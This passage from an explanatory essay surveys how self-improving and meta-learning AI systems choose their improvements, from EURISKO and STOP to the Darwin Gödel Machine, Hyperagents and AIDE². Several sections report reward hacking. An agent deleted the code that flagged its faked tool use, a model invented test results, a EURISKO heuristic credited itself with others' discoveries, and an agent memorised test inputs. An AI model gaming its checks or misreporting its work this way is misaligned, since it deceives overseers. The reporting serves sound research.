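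Training on 16 of these games still produced a better learning rule. New agents that learned with it outscored agents using the untrained rule on all 26 evaluation games: the 16 training games, four other random games and six designed by people. The table gives average scores for the six human-designed games. DQN is a well-known method designed by people.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
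| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

This was a single discovery run with less than 1% as much experience as Disco57's, and its results were uneven. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents came close to DQN, but the other two did worse than the untrained rule. Disco103 was tested with smaller agents and different inputs from those used to discover it, so the table doesn't reproduce its published performance.

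GREMLIN suggests that the outer objective can help without describing anything people want, as long as raising it requires agents to learn. Gaspard still had to decide which random games required learning. He kept only games in which a close variant of DQN, after brief training, beat both fixed actions and simple repeating patterns. A human-designed learning method therefore helped determine which games the new method could learn from.

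### Removing the outer optimiser

In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) tried to stop the regress by removing the top level of optimisation. Their neural network produces both an action and a change to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Those weights also determine its next change to itself, so in principle the network can learn, learn how to learn, and so on, without a separate optimiser for each level.

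Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that a large enough network with fixed weights and a memory can imitate any self-modifying network by storing the changing weights in its memory, so self-modification doesn't let a network compute anything new. But somebody has to set the fixed weights, whereas a fully self-modifying network can start with random weights and change all of them itself.

Random self-modification could just as easily make the network worse, so Kirsch and Schmidhuber added a procedure called fitness monotonic execution:

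1. Keep a collection of versions of the network, along with the average reward each has earned.
2. Choose one at random, favouring those with higher average rewards.
3. Run it for a while, letting it act and modify itself.
4. Add the resulting version to the collection and repeat.

To choose a version, the procedure sorts recent ones into buckets by performance and draws from the better buckets exponentially more often. With four buckets, each drawn from twice as often as the one below, the top bucket would get 8/15 of the draws (about 53%) and the bottom one 1/15 (about 7%). The procedure only gives better-performing versions more running time, and therefore more chances to produce successors, without a formula for how a good version should change.

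Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared their self-modifying network with hill climbing, which applies the same selection to random changes of a fixed size. In one test, the network had to choose between two levers, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. It learned to choose the rewarded lever after about 40 rounds, and hill climbing did equally well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection had favoured better ways of self-modifying as well as better behaviour.

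That is possible, but the network's changes may have suited the task better than random noise from the start. Swapping the self-modification methods of an early and a late version could distinguish the two explanations.

In a third test, the good lever and the bad one swapped places at random intervals. The network adapted only when it received the reward as an input, because no other input indicated the swap.

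Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their procedure counts as a minimal meta-optimiser. It removes the hand-written improver but keeps the evaluator. People chose an explicit, fixed reward for each task. If every version had the same chance of running regardless of its reward, nothing would favour useful self-modifications over harmful ones, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

### Evolving programs with a language model

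A learned rule such as DiscoRL is a mass of numbers that people struggle to interpret. Another approach is to search for algorithms written as ordinary computer code. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve do this by combining a language model with an evolutionary search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process as follows:

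1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scorer, a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers.
2. The system picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with others to serve as inspiration.
3. A language model reads them with their scores and proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The scorer tests the edited program, and the system stores promising results in the database.

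The language model takes the place of random mutation. It can draw on what it has learned about programming and mathematics, but its proposals don't have to be right, because the scorer tests every one. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, needed millions of proposals, and required a scorer that finished within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals, so testing each one can take around 100 hours of computing.

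AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of the instructions that it gives the language model. This changes part of the improver, but the user still sets the goal of the search through the scorer. In Novikov and colleagues' diagram of the system, a human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out the "How?". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as a fitness function that the user typically provides.

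The division worked well in mathematics. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices, which are square grids of numbers, with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice gives a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve evolved a search procedure that found a method that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

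Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems where the goal is to find an object with better properties than any known one. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One was the kissing problem, which is to arrange as many equal spheres as possible so that they touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions.

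### A one per cent saving

AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made a heavily used piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that.

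If a training run used to take 100 days, it now takes 99. A later run of the same kind also takes 99, because the saving doesn't grow by itself. Suppose Google spends the saved computing on more searches like this one, and the savings they find rise in proportion to the effort. A 1% saving then pays for 1% more searching, which adds 1% of 1%, or 0.01 percentage points, to the next saving. That in turn pays for another 0.0001 points, and so on:

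1% + 0.01% + 0.0001% + … ≈ 1.0101%

The feedback has increased the original saving by about a hundredth. Savings would sustain themselves this way only if each led to another at least as large. Separate discoveries can still add up without feedback. If a team found a new 1% saving every time it searched, training time would halve after 69 searches, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5.

The calculation covers only computing time, and AlphaEvolve may speed up research in other ways. Google DeepMind says this kind of code optimisation now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performs better with stronger language models, so a better Gemini should make a better AlphaEvolve. But training the same Gemini in less time doesn't make it a stronger model. Someone has to use the time saved to improve it, and the published figures don't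 show how much the next AlphaEvolve gained from that.

By May 2026, the list of applications was much longer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers regularly use the system to design Google's next AI chips, and that one of its circuit designs has gone into the silicon. In two days, the system also found better rules for managing temporary computer storage, a job that had taken people months. Outside computing, it helped cut one type of error in DNA analysis by 30%, and it raised the share of electricity-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to business customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement.

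### What produces a higher score

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines how such searches achieve their results, using records of 121 runs, each lasting 100 rounds, from four other systems of this kind. The tasks were six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Typically, a few edits produced large gains, and then the score stopped rising. Half of the runs on the contest problems had found their best program by about round 50, and half of those on the mathematical problems by about round 75.

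The chain of edits from the starting program to the best one was also short, with a median of six steps in mathematics and four in the contests. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the result. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score.

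Some of the gains were specific to the score used in the search. The contest problems have a public score, which guided the search, and a private set of tests, which can serve as an audit. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, raising the public score without a matching improvement on the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

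### Problems without a scorer

When no scorer exists, users often have to build one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only by running experiments. For example, someone who asks for a tight packing of circles might get one in which the circles overlap by less than the computer's rounding error, and then have to make the test stricter. The target stays fixed during each search, but the person may change it between searches.

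A language model can supply part of a score. Novikov and colleagues give the example of simplicity, which is hard to define in code. AlphaEvolve can have a model grade each program's simplicity, then either add the grade to the other scores or reject programs that score too low. The grade relies on a standard that nobody has written down, but the program must still pass the tests that a computer can run.

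People can also do the work that the scorer cannot evaluate. In the 2026 announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao describes using such tools to search quickly for counterexamples to a proposed inequality. A counterexample is easy to check, and finding none can help mathematicians decide what to try to prove, but they then have to find a proof by other means.

Some scorers work only when the answer is already known. In the system by Yu and colleagues that writes optimisation programs, one agent can rewrite its own instructions, but a fixed formula grades the results:

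score = (starting value − value reached) / (starting value − best possible value)

The formula gives a program 0 for no progress and 1 for a perfect solution, which makes very different problems comparable. But someone must know the best possible value in advance, so the formula suits practice problems better than open ones.

Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, because a person would take too long to test the thousands of candidates a search produces. In mathematics, computers can check many results, but a useful scorer also has to rate some failures above others. To check the 593 spheres, a computer only needs to confirm that each touches the central sphere and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap. An arrangement of 592 doesn't beat the record, but it scores higher than one of 500, so the search can build on it.

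Proving that 594 spheres can't fit is a different kind of problem, because a proof checker could verify a finished proof but would reject an almost complete proof and a hopeless one alike. Until someone finds a way to score partial progress, an evolutionary search has no basis for keeping the almost complete proof over the hopeless one.

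## What do agents that rewrite their own code try to raise?

AlphaEvolve mostly rewrites programs that people give it. Other systems apply the same process to their own code, so a change they keep can affect how they make the next one. They still need a way to choose between changes, and nearly all use a score on tasks that people selected. Their designers hope that a system that gets better at those tasks will also get better at rewriting itself.

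### EURISKO and its worth numbers

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built an early system of this kind, EURISKO, around 1980. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if something works well, look at extreme cases of it". EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts it studied, so one heuristic could edit another. Each heuristic and concept had a number called its worth. The program spent more time on those with high worth, and a heuristic gained worth when it led to valuable discoveries.

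In 1981, Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of a naval wargame set in space, in which every player has the same imaginary budget. After many simulated battles, it settled on an odd-looking fleet with a large number of slow, heavily armoured ships, and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a new EURISKO fleet won again. Lenat had regularly inspected the results and steered the search, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory. The worth numbers were also well grounded here, because every simulated battle had a winner.

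Worth scores were less reliable when Lenat's program, Eurisko, judged its own discoveries. One new heuristic's worth rose almost to the maximum, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. The heuristic was finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of their discoverers. Heuristics could edit almost any part of the program, so they could also have edited any safeguard against this. Lenat eventually made a small part of the code impossible for heuristics to edit.

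A good score would not have been enough on its own. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed the success of AM, EURISKO's predecessor, to the way it represented ideas. AM stored mathematical concepts as short programs in LISP, a language whose basic operations are close to those of mathematics, so a small edit often produced another meaningful concept. For example, one program tested whether two lists were identical by comparing them item by item. Deleting the comparison left a test of whether the lists had the same length, a step towards the idea of number.

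Heuristics were longer programs, and small edits to them rarely produced anything useful. EURISKO therefore split each heuristic into many small labelled parts, so that changing one part was more likely to make sense. Lenat and Brown concluded that progress depended on a representation in which small changes in form produce meaningful changes in function. People had to design that representation. Modern systems use a language model instead, because it can propose sensible edits to ordinary code.

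### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a short program called the seed improver. Given a solution to some problem and a way to score it, the seed improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, STOP can run it on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is a score for improvers. STOP calculates û by letting an improver work on a set of ordinary tasks and measuring how good its solutions are. The improver's code can change, while the language model, the tasks and the scoring stay the same.

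This score is closer than most to recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, because it measures how well a program improves other programs. It still relies on a guess that an improver that does well on ordinary tasks will also do well on its own code. The rewritten improvers produced better solutions than the seed did when the language model was GPT-4, but self-improvement didn't help with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The loop and the score were the same for all three models, so the difference came from the quality of the models' proposals.

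### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system consists of coding agents, each of which is a language model surrounded by code that gives it tools and instructions. It begins with one simple agent and then repeats these steps:

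1. Choose a parent from the archive of earlier agents.
2. Have a separate language model read the record of one of the parent's failures and suggest an improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates the agents' code and the archive, which can change, from the language model, code repositories and evaluation feedback, which come from outside the system. The rules for running the archive, choosing parents and asking for suggestions are also fixed.

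A low score doesn't keep an agent out of the archive, but it does reduce the agent's chance of becoming a parent. That chance is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent.

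Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems reported in Python software, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. The first agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14% of the Polyglot tasks.

| Version of the system | Best agent on SWE-bench | Best agent on Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
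| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change could damage every later agent, and the system made almost no progress. When the original agent made every modification, the system still achieved more than half of the full gain on both benchmarks, so most of the improvement didn't require a better improver. Self-modification also appears to have helped. The full system gained 10 or 11 points more, and 51% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing.

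The Polyglot scores in the table come from only 50 tasks, which the search also used to choose parents. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. Some of the changes helped beyond the tasks used to select them. They included a tool that replaced selected text instead of overwriting the whole file, and a routine that made several attempts and picked the best. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although it had never trained there. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the first agent. But when the researchers switched the language model of the agent that evolved on Polyglot to either of two versions of Claude, it scored only about one point higher than the first agent.

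In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from pretending to use tools. The language model sometimes made up test results without running any test. The researchers' code added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, and the evaluator treated any markers in the model's own text as signs of a fake. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that added the markers, so the evaluator had nothing to find. Like EURISKO's heuristic, it had changed the record that its score depended on. This agent couldn't see the code that checked for fakes, and this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it.

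### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that solves more programming tasks is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible, because modifying itself is a programming task. But a high-scoring agent might rely on a trick that is hard to build on, or have tangled code that breaks when anyone changes it.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in its clade. Nobody can know this in advance, so the system estimates it from the tests so far:

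estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

In the following family tree, every agent has taken ten tests. A and B are children of the first agent, and each has two children.

| Agent | Parent | Tests passed | Estimate for its clade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | – | 4 of 10 | 36 of 70 (51%) |
| A | First agent | 7 of 10 | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| A1 | A | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
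| A2 | A | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| B | First agent | 5 of 10 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| B1 | B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| B2 | B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) |

A search that always builds on the highest-scoring agent would modify A again, even though both of A's children scored lower than A. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be less likely to choose A because it already has two children, but would still choose it about 1.8 times as often as B. The clade estimate favours B over A because B's children scored higher than B. It also favours B1 and B2, though based on only ten tests each. The Huxley-Gödel Machine allows for this uncertainty by choosing parents partly at random, with less randomness as its budget runs out.

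Wang and colleagues measured how well different estimates correlated with the best score that an agent's descendants reached, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They left out the results most closely tied to that best score, so that the clade estimate wouldn't already include it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.29 with descendants' success on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, compared with 0.78 and 0.63 for the clade estimate. These correlations are weighted toward agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the gap on SWE-bench is much smaller, with 0.41 for the benchmark scores and 0.51 for the clade estimate.

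The better estimate led to somewhat better agents. With 800 tests for each system and the same first agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in processor time was clearer (517 hours instead of 1,231), although part of it came from running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent solved 40.1% of the unseen tasks in a related benchmark, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor.

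The clade estimate is more forward-looking than an agent's own score, but it is computed from results on the same tests. It also can't fully determine whether B's children did well because B was skilled at modifying code or because they inherited code that was easy to improve. Either would be a reason to choose B as a parent, but only the first would show that the system had become better at improving itself.

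### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed set of instructions tells a language model how to look for the next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes those instructions editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. This matters most outside programming, where getting better at a task, such as writing poetry, need not make an agent better at editing code.

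The researchers had hyperagents work on two tasks in the same run, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions, the scoring rules that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. For the robot task, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and their final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds each.

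| Version of the system | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The original meta agent makes every modification | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for programming | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Both the archive and the editable meta agent clearly helped. Hyperagents did slightly better than the version adapted by hand, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The starting score of zero for paper decisions is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to use that format.

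Next, the researchers tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general. They froze meta agents from these runs and gave each of them, and the original meta agent, 50 attempts to improve a task agent at a new job, which was grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. All started from the same task agent, which scored zero. The original meta agent made no progress in the median run, while the evolved ones reached 0.62. When the researchers transferred only the evolved task agent and kept the original meta agent, the gain was just 0.10.

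This is close to a swap test, and it is the best evidence from any of these systems that an improver got better at improving. The evolved meta agents had added useful general tools, such as a record of how each change affected performance and a memory of which ideas had worked. However, the new task started from a formatting failure, which gave an experienced meta agent an easy first gain. After 200 rounds of self-modification, hyperagents that started from evolved agents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, not a significant difference. The earlier experience seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score.

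### AIDE² and its private scores

The most detailed experiment of this kind so far comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent's code to make the agent better at improving other programs. STOP has a similar aim, but AIDE² uses harder and more varied tasks.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and tries to improve it, for example by training a more accurate model or finding a better method for a scheduling puzzle. It sees a public score for each attempt and continues until it has spent a fixed amount of money, which covers both its language model and the cost of running its programs. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all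 the tasks:

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best one. AIDE² accepts the rewrite only if its grade is higher. The budget per task is fixed, so an agent can't raise its grade by spending more. The inner agent never sees the private scores, so it can't adjust its solutions to them directly.

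*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same company, examined what happens when visible tests are an agent's only guide. Coding agents built programs ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. They could see tests of each feature but not the tests that combined features. Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often much worse. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, and further search didn't reliably reduce it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. But some of the gap may come from honest attempts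 that didn't fully work.

In AIDE², about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public scores. Selecting by public score would have accepted them.

In its main run, AIDE² tested 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, raising the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE_human, a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites in two further runs. The accepted rewrites in the main run raised the grade by an average of about 0.011, while Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise. Some acceptances may therefore have been partly luck, so the final grade is probably a little too high.

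The researchers used the private scores to audit the inner agent, but the outer loop used the same scores to guide development. They therefore audited the outer loop on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | AIDE_human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
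| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so the improvement extended beyond the tasks used to select it. Its lead over AIDE_human was large in programming contests and too small to matter on FML-Bench. The weather result is the most striking because none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting, but it comes from three attempts at a single task. The last two accepted rewrites made less difference, since the agent from step 47 was about as good as the final one on everything except the programming contests.

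Many of the gains came from better use of the budget. The starting agent always worked on its best solution and sent the language model its entire history each time. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and sent only a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which left money for more attempts.

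Reward hacking also fell, although AIDE² had not selected for that directly. The researchers asked agents to speed up small pieces of code that run on graphics chips, then put the results into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the code looked faster when tested alone but lost more than half its speed advantage, or crashed, in the real program. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the agent from step 47 and 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for AIDE_human. The test had 38 cases, so the rate fell from 21 cases to 12 between the starting and final agents, and the final agent had three fewer than AIDE_human.

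Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is that the final agent, whenever it asks for code, adds a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. Such a reminder would help an agent selected on private scores. The final agent also contains a repair to one task's private scoring program, which had marked every test as failed whenever a single test crashed. The repair was legitimate, but it means that a rewrite could affect part of the scoring meant to judge it.

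AIDE_human proposed every rewrite in the main run, so the agent doing the rewriting stayed the same while the research agent changed seven times. In this respect, the run resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made every modification. The gains accumulated and the research agent improved, but the run doesn't show that an agent became better at making improvements. A separate trial with an evolved agent in the outer loop was inconclusive.

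### Are these systems open-ended?

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper calls the process "open-ended evolution" in its title, and Hyperagents makes a similar claim. The claim has some basis, because the agents write in a general-purpose programming language and so could in principle turn into almost any program. The archive also keeps weak agents that may lead to useful ones, as POET and MAP-Elites do.

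What the search rewards is much narrower.

| System | What it can rewrite | What decides which versions it builds on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EURISKO | its concepts and most of its heuristics | worth, partly based on simulated battles |
| STOP | the improver | the quality of the solutions it produces |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the coding agent | benchmark score and number of children |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | the coding agent | benchmark scores of the agent and its descendants |
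| Hyperagents | the task agent and the meta agent | task scores and number of children |
| AIDE² | the research agent | average private score |

None of the five modern systems measures whether a new agent behaves differently from earlier ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's "novelty bonus" depends only on how few working children an agent has, so a childless agent that is almost identical to its parent gets the full bonus. The system also never chooses an agent with a perfect score as a parent, so if every agent in the archive solved every task, it would have no agent left to modify.

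In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues describe open-endedness as continual discovery "without a fixed objective or predefined end". Their own system isn't open-ended by that standard because, as they acknowledge, its tasks and evaluation stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also says that its system's self-improvement is tied to a single objective, and suggests letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. POET already evolves obstacle courses along with its agents, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine allows evaluators to change.

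In practice, a fixed benchmark may leave plenty of room for improvement. An agent that solves half of its tasks is far from the maximum score, and the best agents also improved on tasks that weren't used to select them. The limit is more serious when the score only measures agreement with decisions people have already made. In the paper-review task, an agent with a perfect score would accept and reject exactly the same papers as the conferences did, including any they had judged wrongly. An agent with better judgement than the conferences would score lower.

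## What happens when a system judges its own progress?

An outside score can hold a system back once the system's judgement is better than the score. A system that judged its own work might avoid that limit, because its standard could rise with its ability. A language model can reward itself without an answer key by grading its answers, by checking whether several of them agree, or by measuring how confident it was when it wrote them. All of these methods have produced gains, at least at first, but the rewards can keep rising after the answers stop improving.

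### A model that marks its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model both to write answers and to score them. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each out of five, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Training then made the model more likely to write the highest-scoring answer and less likely to write the lowest-scoring one. The updated model wrote and scored the next batch of answers.

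People supplied the starting standard. The first version learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The researchers kept a judging example only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Two rounds of self-judging followed.

| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human examples only | 9.9% | 78.7% |
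| After one round of self-judging | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge, although it received no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this came from getting better at following instructions in general. If so, a retained change had improved part of the improver, which is what recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires. But they expected the effect to level off. The answers also became more than twice as long, and another language model decided the wins. Such judges tend to favour long answers, but a blind comparison on 50 prompts, judged by the researchers themselves, agreed with the automatic results. The gains in mathematics and reasoning were small.

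*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train the judge directly. The same model also acted as a meta-judge, which compared two judgements of the same answer and picked the more accurate one. Over four rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same safeguard against long answers but no meta-judge reached 35.5%.

The meta-judge soon developed a bias of its own, preferring the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those preferences made the judge more generous, and its average mark rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five. A judge that gives nearly everything top marks can't tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and its improved agreement with human rankings didn't last through the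 later ones. Adding a meta-judge had moved the problem of measuring improvement up a level, as adding another loop does in meta-learning.

### Agreement and confidence

Questions with short, definite answers allow a simpler reward, such as R-Zero's majority vote over repeated answers. Confidence rewards need only one answer. One version averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the n words, or parts of words, that it wrote:

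reward = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

The reward is about −0.11 if every word had a probability of 0.9 and −0.69 if every word had a probability of 0.5, whether or not the answer is true.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these rewards sharpen the preferences the model already has. Suppose a model's chance of giving the correct answer is 60% on one question, 55% on a second and 30% on a third, where it gives the same wrong answer the other 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, it gets the first two right and the third wrong, for an accuracy of 67%. Further training on the same questions can't help, because the model now gives the same wrong answer to the third question every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a single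 question with a majority-vote reward makes the model always give the answer it initially favoured.

The jump from 48% to 67% is still useful. *SeRL* (2025) describes the benefit as getting the accuracy of a vote from a single answer, which saves computing time. But it is a one-time gain, and it didn't last in experiments by He and colleagues, where accuracy rose and then fell with every self-generated reward they tested. The timing of the collapse depended more on how often the model's initial confidence matched the truth than on engineering choices. The exception was training on small, specialised sets of questions, which avoided collapse even when all the answers the model initially favoured were wrong.

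*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case of collapse. After 846 training steps on science questions with a majority-vote reward, a model gave the final answer "0" to two unrelated problems, one about dissolving sugar and one about a spinning wheel, although its working contained the correct answer both times. Every attempt ended in "0", so every attempt matched the majority and earned full reward, and training had no higher-scoring answer left to move the model towards. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case. When a model was trained on competition mathematics with majority votes, its answers came to agree with each other much faster than when it was trained with true labels, without a matching gain in accuracy.

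### Why wrong votes can still teach

Sharpening, which makes a model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often, doesn't explain all the gains. In one earlier experiment, training a model on majority votes raised the accuracy of its majority answers from 66% to 85% on a mathematics test. Sharpening alone should not have raised that accuracy.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at a whole batch of questions together. Training combines the updates from all the questions in a batch into one change to the model. Each question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to it, so a single wrong label does little harm. The harm depends on whether the wrong labels push the model in the same direction. If 100 wrong labels each push one unit, the combined push is 100 units when they all push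 the same way, but only about ten when their directions are unrelated, because most of it cancels out.

The researchers tested this by corrupting true labels. If a random share ε of the labels is reversed, the expected change to the model is

(1 − 2ε) × the change with true labels

When 30% of the labels are reversed at random (ε = 0.3), the change is 40% as large but has the same direction, and their measurements agreed with this. They then reversed the same share of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. The change no longer had the same direction, because every error favoured short answers. In the five models they examined at the start of training, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as random errors.

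This makes self-generated labels more useful than the sharpening argument suggests, but the result applies to one training step at a time. Over a full run, the model trained on true labels finished ahead. The model that answered "0" also shows how errors can become shared when one habit spreads to every question. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards favouring a certain kind of answer on every question, such as confident answers or ones a learned judge prefers, did measurably worse than true labels. A model that marks its own work is likely to give that kind of reward.

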